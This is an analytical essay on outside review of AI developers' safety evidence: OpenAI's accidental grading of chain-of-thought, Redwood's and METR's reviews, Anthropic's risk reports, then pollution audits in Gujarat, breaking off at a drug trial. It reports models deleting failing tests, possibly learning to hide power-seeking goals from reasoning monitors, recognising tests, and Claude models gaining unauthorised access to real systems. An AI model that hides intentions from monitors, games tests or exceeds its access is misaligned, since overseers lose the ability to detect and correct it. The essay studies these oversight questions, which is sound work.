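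The rule exists because a model whose reasoning is scored might learn to write reasoning that scores well. OpenAI left the reasoning out of the scoring in its anti-scheming training for the same reason. Scoring it could make cheating harder to catch. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor with access to an AI agent's reasoning and actions was very successful at noticing when the agent cheated on programming tasks. Suppose a model writes "I can't fix this function, so I'll delete the test it fails" and then deletes the test. If a grader lowers the score because of that sentence, the model may learn to stop deleting tests, or it may only learn to stop writing the sentence. In the second case, the cheating continues and the monitor no longer has the best evidence of it.

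### How much training was involved

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when a grader can see a model's reasoning, and found the error by running the system on past training. According to Ninzaverse, a newsletter on AI, the system alerts the researcher responsible and then posts the case in a company-wide channel. The newsletter reports that the error affected at least seven models, all from the GPT-5 family, and lasted for months.

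The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw OpenAI's draft, reports in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. This figure may refer to all the reinforcement learning or to only one portion of it. Redwood's reviewer assumed the former, which is the worse case. OpenAI had published the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March, so its analysis of the error came about two months too late to affect the decision to release the model.

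### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI first checked whether the reasoning had influenced the graders by comparing a grader that saw it with one that did not. The two agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different prompts. Any effect of seeing the reasoning was therefore roughly no larger than the effect of slightly rewording the prompt.

OpenAI then scored the trained models for monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell important things about a model's actions, such as whether they will do harm. The score came from *Monitoring Monitorability*, and Yan and Hewitt (2026) explain how such a score works in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Researchers change something that may alter a model's behaviour, and a second AI model judges from the reasoning whether the behaviour changed. The score is essentially the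 share of changed cases that the judge catches multiplied by the share of unchanged cases that it clears. A judge that catches 80% of the changed cases and clears 90% of the unchanged ones gets 0.72, and one that flags every case gets zero.

This score stayed fairly constant through the stages of training the error affected. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training, presumably without the error, and the score was no different. That is the best evidence in the analysis, because it shows what would have happened if the graders had never seen the reasoning. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the only evidence for that model is a comparison of its scores during training. A constant score could hide some damage if the score would otherwise have risen.

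Finally, OpenAI tested how much grading of the reasoning it takes to change what a model writes. Various amounts of training did not change the measured properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. In all but one of these experiments, the grading affected more samples than it had in any released model.

### What Redwood accepted

OpenAI gave Redwood an early draft about a week before Redwood published its review, and OpenAI staff discussed the analysis with the reviewers in detail. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. The reviewer had read *Monitoring Monitorability* and found no major problem with the measure. The reviewer considered the evidence moderately strong because it rules out a large, easily measured effect, which had been a real possibility.

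The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. For example, if a reader had raised their estimate of some danger from 1% to 2% on hearing about the error, the evidence should bring it back down to 1.2%. The 80% figure is a personal judgement, not a calculation from OpenAI's data, but it is more useful than a bare statement of agreement because it shows how much concern remains.

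### What Redwood found unsupported

Most of the remaining concern is about effects too small or too rare for OpenAI's tests to detect. Redwood's reviewer guesses that two graders that don't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ. If so, the comparison could easily miss a grader that changed its verdict in 1% of cases because it had seen the reasoning.

A 1% effect could matter because the training was so large. The reviewer supposes the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of the run used the affected grader, and the reasoning changed the verdict in 1% of those cases, the error would have influenced up to 1.5 billion tokens. That would be more reinforcement learning, on a more capable model, than in almost any published study of how quickly such training damages monitorability. The reviewer calls the size of the run the most important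 fact missing from OpenAI's post. OpenAI knows the size but treats it as commercially sensitive.

This argument assumes that weak pressure adds up in proportion. If so, ten million trajectories in which the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the usual variation in scores would change a model about as much as 1,000 trajectories scored on the reasoning alone. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against this but thinks teams at the leading developers probably understand it much better. OpenAI could have made the estimate firmer by publishing a figure the reviewer asked for: the average difference between scores given with and without the reasoning, divided by the normal spread of scores.

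In the review's most worrying scenario, the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants power for purposes its developer did not intend, but only in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks it down only in those cases. The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while its reasoning otherwise stayed the same. The monitorability score would not change, because its tests cover other behaviour.

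The review multiplies 1.5% by 0.1% and gets 0.015% of all trajectories, but the correct figure is 0.0015%, or 15 in every million. The scenario therefore involves a tenth of the training pressure the review suggests, which makes it somewhat less plausible. The upper limit of 1.5 billion tokens was calculated separately and is correct.

OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons, which may well be good. If people or automated monitors at OpenAI had read enough of the transcripts, they would probably have noticed a model that mentioned such goals once in a thousand attempts. But nothing OpenAI has published rules out the scenario. The experiments with deliberate grading don't rule it out either, because they measured properties such as confidence, which can show up in any transcript. A rare admission might disappear after much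 more or much less training than it takes to change a model's general tone. The reviewer asked OpenAI to run versions of the experiments aimed at such rare admissions.

The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the error had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similar warning signs. If it had, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal attempts to do something harmful. The greater loss would be evidence about whether the model has bad goals at all. The model might also misbehave in subtle ways that it never put into words, and later models trained partly on its outputs might inherit the problem.

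Redwood also thinks that other parts of normal training, such as teaching new models from the outputs of old ones and scoring outputs alone, may do more than this error did to make reasoning less revealing. It therefore advises companies and campaigners not to focus too much on keeping graders away from the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt's experiments, which used badly designed scoring, support Redwood's concern.

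The analysis as a whole looks more convincing the more a reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer finds it very reasonable if every gap in the evidence has an innocent explanation, and somewhat weaker if readers ignore the claims for which OpenAI gave no evidence. The reviewer calls it "absolutely not convincing" for readers who suspect OpenAI of choosing its evidence to persuade them. An external audit is mainly useful to these readers. The reviewer does not accuse OpenAI of selective reporting, and OpenAI's decision to publish the error is some evidence against it.

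### What OpenAI changed, and the other two reviewers

The first draft left out information that Redwood's reviewer considered crucial. OpenAI then edited the post to answer all of the reviewer's most important questions and address Redwood's main criticisms. These edits helped, because a reader of the first draft would have struggled to judge some of its main claims. But Redwood mentions no new experiment and no change in OpenAI's conclusion, so the review seems to have improved how OpenAI described its evidence more than the evidence itself. The recommendations on gpt-oss, by contrast, had led OpenAI to correct one test and retrain on different data.

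Redwood also says it wants to do more reviews of this kind and invites other companies to get in touch. Its long list of reservations suggests that this interest had little influence on what it wrote.

Ninzaverse reports that METR and Apollo Research also reviewed the draft, but not what either of them received, accepted or disputed. Without that information, their involvement adds little to a reader's confidence, since METR, for example, might have agreed with every sentence or raised an objection that OpenAI declined to act on. Readers learn much more when a reviewer publishes its own position, as METR did with its list of recommendations on gpt-oss.

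### Anthropic's similar errors

Anthropic had already disclosed errors of the same kind. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents. The largest exposed a share of the training about five times the 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

| Models | Training exposed | How it happened or came to light |
|---|---|---|
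| Claude Opus 4 | Redwood gives no figure | Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to keep the reasoning out of scoring; METR and Anthropic later cleared this up |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training | A technical error, which Anthropic noticed and reported in the system card |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of training episodes | Another technical error, which went unnoticed for a long time; Anthropic reported it in a risk update on Mythos |

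A reader commenting on Redwood's post quotes a passage, apparently from Anthropic, that places the exposure in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The 8% would then be concentrated in those areas, and any effect on the reasoning might be too.

Redwood mainly criticizes Anthropic's processes. It says Anthropic should have changed them after finding the smaller error in Opus 4.6 to prevent a recurrence, yet the larger error also affected Mythos. Redwood speculates that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. More broadly, it worries that if a company can't be sure it trained a model as planned, its other safety assessments are also less reliable. For example, tests of deception would be less reliable if the test scenarios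 had accidentally ended up in the training data.

Redwood estimates that one person should have been able to notice the larger error in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable check on new training tasks would have taken about two weeks of work. One simple method is to look at 100 random examples of exactly what the graders receive. If 8% of all examples include the reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.92^100, or more than 99.9%. The same check would have had about a 78% chance of catching OpenAI's error, assuming it affected 1.5% of all examples, but only about a 1% chance of catching the smaller error in Opus 4.6. Somebody would have had to read about 30,000 examples to have a 95% chance of catching that one. For errors that rare, Redwood suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the score moves.

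Redwood does not treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company reported the errors itself and its risk report relied little on being able to monitor the reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, but he doubts that the accidental grading is the main cause. He thinks a more likely cause is that Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its private reasoning and its answer, so training on the answers affects both.

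Redwood mentions no comparison of models trained with and without Anthropic's larger error, no outside review of the error's consequences like the one OpenAI arranged, and no reply from Anthropic to the criticism. On this evidence, OpenAI handled its error better, because it scanned its past training and published an analysis that outsiders could criticise.

In the same post, however, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of the scoring. Redwood had this impression because the models often stated openly that they intended to misbehave, and because it had heard that people at the company were working hard on the problem. Both may have been true, but OpenAI's own scan later showed that some graders had seen the reasoning. Redwood was well informed, yet only the training records could have corrected its mistake.

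### Reviewing an analysis and rerunning it

Nothing in Redwood's account suggests that the reviewers reran any of OpenAI's tests. They could judge whether the conclusion followed from the reported results, and found a scenario the results left open, but they could not check the results themselves. If the detection system had missed half of the affected runs, the true share for GPT-5.4 Thinking would be 3% instead of 1.5%, and the draft would have looked the same. They also could not know whether OpenAI had tried other measures of monitorability and left out any that had fallen.

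A rerun with the original transcripts, graders and code would address some of these doubts. An auditor could confirm how often the graders agreed and catch scoring errors, but still couldn't detect a 1% effect. The review probably clarified what the null finding meant more than a rerun alone would have.

To go further, an auditor would need access to OpenAI's records and permission to run new tests. The detection system is the obvious place to start. The auditor could deliberately expose the reasoning to the graders in 50 small training runs and count how many the system catches. The auditor could also calculate the difference in scores that Redwood asked for, which requires no further training.

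An auditor could also test Redwood's worst scenario. If a model mentioned forbidden goals in 0.1% of attempts before the affected stage of training, 10,000 saved transcripts from that time should contain about ten mentions. If 10,000 later transcripts on similar tasks contained none, the auditor would have good reason to think something had changed, though not necessarily because of the grading. If the earlier transcripts contained none either, the scenario would be much less plausible. Repeating the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking without the error would provide stronger evidence about the cause, but it would cost far more, and OpenAI would probably have to reveal the size of the run.

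Outsiders can do very little of this without OpenAI's help. OpenAI has released datasets and reference code for its monitorability tests, so other researchers can examine the method and try it on open models. But some of the tests use private or restricted data, and the public cannot see the full reasoning of OpenAI's own models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI includes the tools and computing power to test for itself whether training encouraged models to work against their developer. Apollo may therefore soon be better placed than any of the three reviewers was in May.

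## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Redwood could not check the results behind OpenAI's analysis of its grading error. METR could check some parts of Anthropic's risk reports more thoroughly because it could question the company about unpublished evidence. METR published five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

A risk report covers the overall danger from a company's models, so its conclusion depends on many smaller safety results, most of them null findings. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for severe risks, now provides for a report every three to six months. The commitment to outside checking is weaker. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company says only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review.

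### The pilot report and its two reviews

Anthropic's first report, a trial run released in October 2025, covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. The report examined nine ways sabotage might happen, such as a model corrupting the training data of its successors. It relied on the general claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

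*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came out with two reviews. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal one for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and METR wrote the external one. Both teams could read the passages that Anthropic (2025) removed from the public version. Both accepted the company's risk estimate but doubted parts of the argument, and Bowman's team largely agreed with their criticisms. Judged by the verdicts alone, the external review seems to have added little.

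METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

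METR's advantage was that it asked a precise question that somebody at Anthropic had to answer in writing, and then asked how they knew. It had no better information than the internal team, which was reviewing the same report during the same weeks and worked for the company that held the training records. An internal reviewer could have asked the same questions, and may have caught other errors before METR saw a draft, so this one case is weak evidence that outsiders are generally better at finding errors. It does show that a mistaken belief about the training can persist while an internal review and a careful report are both under way.

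The correction mattered because it weakened the second claim. Anthropic had argued that a model unable to hide complicated reasoning would eventually reveal a bad motive. METR replied that leaving a motive unmentioned might not be complicated. Pressure on the chain of thought could teach a model not to mention it, as in Redwood's worst scenario for OpenAI's error. The model might also learn to recognise tests without reasoning about them in words. METR thought both possibilities were unlikely to create much danger in a model as limited as Opus 4, but it considered Anthropic overconfident in ruling them out.

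An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published review lists 12, three of them significant. Some of the 12 are new, so more than 11 of the original issues no longer appear, many because Anthropic changed its report.

METR still had to take much on trust. It got permission to interview employees privately to look for misrepresentation, choosing people who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but it managed to interview only one. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, which is reassuring, but the interview would not have exposed a problem in another team. METR also relied on, but could not verify, Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

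### A survey of 16 employees

By February 2026, Anthropic's models were scoring near the maximum on most of its tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show what the models couldn't do. Anthropic still had to show in that month's risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development (R&D), including research on AI itself, and its main evidence was a survey of 16 staff members.

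METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) describes the survey's crucial question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic messaged the five to ask what they had meant. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report then stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

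One of the five had never directly given the new answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and it counted them with the others. In the summary of its original review, METR describes this as miscounting a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic could accurately have written that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one did not directly answer. It may have understood the sixteenth person correctly, but it reported an answer that this person had not given, and readers of the published report could not have known.

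The miscount was a small part of the survey's problems. METR's other objections would have applied even if all 16 had answered.

| Feature of the survey | METR's objection | How serious METR considered it |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer was "under 50%" | The risk could be anywhere from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| It relied on staff judging AI's effect on their work | People judge this poorly, especially for a model they have barely used | Significant |
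| Anthropic followed up only the five more worrying answers | A conversation may push people towards a reassuring answer | Minor |
| The title and introduction named the danger level at stake, and a heading mentioned abilities "we don't expect to see" | The wording may encourage people to understate the model's abilities | Minor |
| It had 16 responses | The sample is small | Minor |

The coarse answer scale is the most serious problem. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, which nobody would call very low, they would all have chosen the lowest answer and the report would have read the same. METR suggested adding a "below 1%" option or letting people write in any percentage.

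The follow-up arguably deserves a harsher rating than METR gave it. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anybody. But Anthropic questioned only the five people out of 16 (31%) who had not chosen the lowest answer. If those five misread the question, some of the other eleven may have misread it too, and their corrected answers could have been more worrying, so Anthropic should have questioned all 16 or none.

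METR also thought the survey asked about the wrong thing. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of the research, AI research would not be completely automated, but progress could still become dramatically faster and bring the same dangers. A survey about replacing a researcher could miss this. METR also wanted an explicit argument for using AI research as an early warning for other fields. It said the assumption is probably right, but someone needs to show that AI research would be automated before, for example, dangerous work in biology.

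### Accepting the conclusion on other evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous science. It also drew on private correspondence in which Anthropic described how staff used the model and gave examples of its mistakes. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

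An example with invented figures shows how both judgements can be right. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can automate research. The survey would be reassuring 90% of the time if the model can't, but also 50% of the time if it can, because the question is so coarse. A reassuring survey then lowers the 10% only to about 6%. Months of public use are much more informative. If a capable model had only a 5% chance of going unnoticed for that long, the fact that nobody had noticed the capability would lower the 6% to about 0.3%, leaving the reader confident even though the survey contributed very little.

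The evidence from months of public use became available only after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so it could not have supported the release decision. Such evidence would also be unavailable for a model that a company uses only internally. METR found no critical issues, which it defined as issues likely to change the report's conclusion, but it says it would probably have called some issues critical if it had lacked outside evidence and Anthropic had not supplied more.

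METR had relied on the same kind of evidence two months earlier, when it reviewed a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. Its main concern was that evaluation awareness might have distorted the alignment assessment, Anthropic's set of tests for harmful tendencies. METR had also noticed some mild misbehaviour that the assessment missed, and inferred that there might be more. It was more confident that the risk was very low because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR had good access by the usual standards, reading five redacted passages and receiving answers to more than two dozen questions.

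In the spring of 2026, METR twice published two versions of a review, one of Anthropic's report as METR first received it and one that took expected corrections into account. For the survey, METR expected Anthropic to disclose that one respondent had never answered directly, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements that staff had been asked to imagine. METR removed one significant and one minor issue in response. The answer scale, the follow-ups and the sample size did not change. As with Redwood's review of OpenAI's analysis, outside review improved the description of the evidence much more than the evidence itself. Publishing both versions at least lets readers see what the company would have said without a reviewer.

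Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the May review, but did neither. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, which would be an improvement because readers can't see what a veto has blocked.

### What changed in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August was much longer than the pilot. In ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the author counts 186 pages and notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low". Automated R&D stayed at "low", but with less conviction, since the best tests had reached their ceiling. (METR had summarised the February claim as "very low", although the February text also used the phrase "low for the time being".)

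Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, to reflect greater uncertainty. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the earlier, lower rating. Raising it anyway was a sensible response to surprises, and it suggests that the company had come to trust its arguments less, as METR had advised.

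Anthropic's August report responds to several of METR's earlier criticisms. It lists evaluation awareness among its limitations, and Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic concedes models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe and that its methods for measuring this are imperfect. METR had recommended in 2025 that Anthropic test how well its monitors catch misbehaviour, and the report has a section on evaluations of its automated monitoring. It also announces a new threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's objection about evaluation awareness still stood, however, because acknowledging that a test may be unreliable does not fix it.

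Unusually, Claude also reviewed the misalignment assessment. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code for this review. Few human outsiders have had access to as much material. But this is at best a form of internal review, because Mythos 5 was one of the main models under assessment and would have a reason to approve the report if it had bad goals.

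### METR's two autumn reviews

METR reviewed two parts of the August report with very different access. For the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic engaged them before announcing the employee-like access that METR has had since October 2026. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions. During Anthropic's check, METR made minor changes in response to feedback but changed none of its conclusions.

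Reviewers in that position would struggle to find a false statement like the one about training pressure in 2025, because that correction came from written questions about evidence outside the report. Their endorsement should therefore count for less than METR's endorsement of the pilot, even though the organisation is the same and the report is more elaborate.

METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November as part of a much deeper investigation. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR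 also found the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

METR worked with internal data and interviews for 11 weeks, and its estimates appeared in a companion report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People still directed the work. METR had described a very similar situation in May, when it objected that a survey about replacing researchers could miss a large acceleration that happened without full automation.

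The evidence that had reassured METR in May would have been misleading here. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could reasonably argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The acceleration became clear once METR included models that Anthropic had not released, and public silence about such models is not evidence because the public has never used them.

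The companion report also used staff opinions, despite METR's earlier doubts about them. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. That figure can be consistent with a 1.9-fold rise in the rate of progress, because the two measure different things. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, for example because people still had to wait for training runs, the work as a whole would go 1.85 times as fast. The staff may also have overestimated the gain, as METR warned in May that people do. The benchmark trend is better evidence, and it meant that METR did not have to rely on staff opinions alone.

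### What the public could check

Anthropic redacted none of METR's earlier reviews of its risk reports, but it redacted a good deal this time. thezvi reports that the redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said Anthropic redacted the details because they were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster.

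The second reason is strong if METR is right about the danger of acceleration. Still, readers have to trust METR's account, instead of Anthropic's, of evidence they can't see. METR has fewer reasons than Anthropic to slant the result. According to KSL, it takes no payment for such work, although it accepts free access to models. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. In the pilot, the redactions had been small cuts to Anthropic's own report, and METR could say of each that publishing the text would have had little benefit.

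Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and fast progress attracts investors even if it worries people concerned with safety. A company in that position could be tempted to exaggerate acceleration to one audience and play it down to the other. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which makes the understatement in the August report more puzzling, unless the company's view had changed since July.

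The public also had to wait about 12 weeks after the report for the review, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, in her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that the company would report in the following weeks on where it stood against that policy. In early November, readers therefore had an outside assessment of the July models but no official assessment of the models Anthropic was then using.

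### An eleven-month gap in a safeguard

The August report also disclosed a failure that no published review had mentioned. For eleven months, filters meant to catch conversations about chemical or biological weapons had not run on some of Anthropic's traffic. The Next Web reports that 133 million conversations were affected, all of them chats by contractors. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result, though no higher than "low".

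The modest rating is plausible, because contractors are a smaller and more identifiable group than the general public, and a missing filter does harm only if somebody tries to misuse the model. The failure is more troubling as evidence about Anthropic's controls. If the conversations were spread evenly, about 400,000 a day went through without the filters. Either no routine check covered this traffic, or a check existed and took eleven months to find the gap. A simple control would be a daily test that sends a harmless message through every route to the model, using a message the filters must block, and alerts someone if it gets through. That would have limited the gap to about a day.

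Anthropic's internal review of the February report, which the company showed to METR, also missed the gap. The gap lasted eleven months and came to light by mid-August 2026, so it must have begun by mid-September 2025, well before the report appeared. Anthropic published the report without correcting its rating for chemical and biological weapons. METR could not have caught the error because it did not review the two sections on those weapons.

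SecureBio's pilot review of the earlier report was the outside check with expertise in biology, but that was probably not the expertise needed to find this problem. A biologist can judge whether a filter blocks the right material and whether the account of the danger makes sense, but both could have been excellent while the filter was switched off for one group of users. Attacking the public product would not have exposed the gap either, since the affected chats came from contractors. SecureBio could have found it only by examining logs of the contractors' traffic, sending test messages through the same channel, or asking Anthropic to prove that the filters ran everywhere.

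An auditor with the logs could have found the missing filter quickly. If the unfiltered chats made up 1% of all traffic, a random sample of 300 conversations would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. A better method would be to get a list of every route to the model and sample a few conversations from each, which would reveal the missing filter even if the unfiltered route carried only a tiny share of the traffic. But it would be hard to know that the list was complete, because a company that has forgotten to protect a route may also forget to list it.

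### Searches that missed things

Preparing evidence for an outsider can expose such omissions even before the outsider reads it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a July search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, which found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search, which AI agents carried out, missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic noticed these transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

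In its review of the pilot, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that a null finding like this one would be more convincing. After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

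That is a far better search, but finding four known incidents out of four is a weak test of it. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four 5% of the time, and the people who designed this search already knew what the four looked like. Planting 60 artificial incidents of varied kinds would be a better test. If the search found all 60, Anthropic could say with 95% confidence that the search catches at least 95% of incidents like those.

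## Evidence from factory pollution audits and a re-analysed drug trial

We cannot tell from the AI cases so far how much difference an outside auditor makes, because nobody has compared different kinds of audit in a controlled experiment. Researchers in other fields have come closer to measuring this. In India, economists changed how pollution auditors were assigned and paid, but kept their access to the factories the same. In medicine, outsiders obtained a drug company's trial records and reached the opposite conclusion from the published paper.

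### The pollution experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied environmental auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many highly polluting factories to submit an audit every year. Normally the factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and smoke, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

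This system already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

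The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. Duflo's team randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
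- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found 56% of the readings within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported another 29% as within them. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. For fine particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 73% of factories as between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

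Under the new system, the gap between the auditors and the colleges shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Auditors booked their visits in advance under both systems, so a factory could run its filters properly on the day, much as a model may behave better when it recognises a test. This may explain some of the original gap without any dishonesty by the auditors, but it can't explain the improvement. Better auditors can't explain it either, because firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations under the new one.

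About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at those in the comparison group. This result is less secure than the one about reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. These factories faced the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

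### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The experiment can't show which of the four changes made the auditors more honest, because every factory under the new system got all four at once. Separating their effects would have required a group of factories for each change, and 473 factories were too few. Some of the changes probably wouldn't work alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but factories still chose them, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If auditors were paid more but not checked, they might keep the extra money without reporting more honestly.

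When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the trend under the old one. This suggests that the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. There was also tentative evidence that auditors whose work had recently been checked became more accurate at factories that still chose and paid them. If so, repeat checks have some effect even when the company controls the auditor's pay.

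The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't show that independent payment is enough. The evidence from finance that Duflo and colleagues cite is consistent with a conflict of interest, but it isn't experimental. For example, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two credit agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

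Some market forces favor honest auditing. Even in Gujarat, there was some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but this clearly wasn't enough to keep most reports honest. The new system wasn't very expensive. Duflo's team put its cost at $1,300 per factory, including pollution control, and its benefits at $7,300, although they call these figures far from definitive.

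### A drug company's claims about benefit

Readers of a drug trial can't take their own measurements, as the auditors in Gujarat could, so they depend on what the researchers choose to report. Between 1994 and 1998, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, ran a trial known as Study 329. It compared the antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil) with an older drug, imipramine, and a placebo in 275 adolescents with major depression. The main phase lasted eight weeks.

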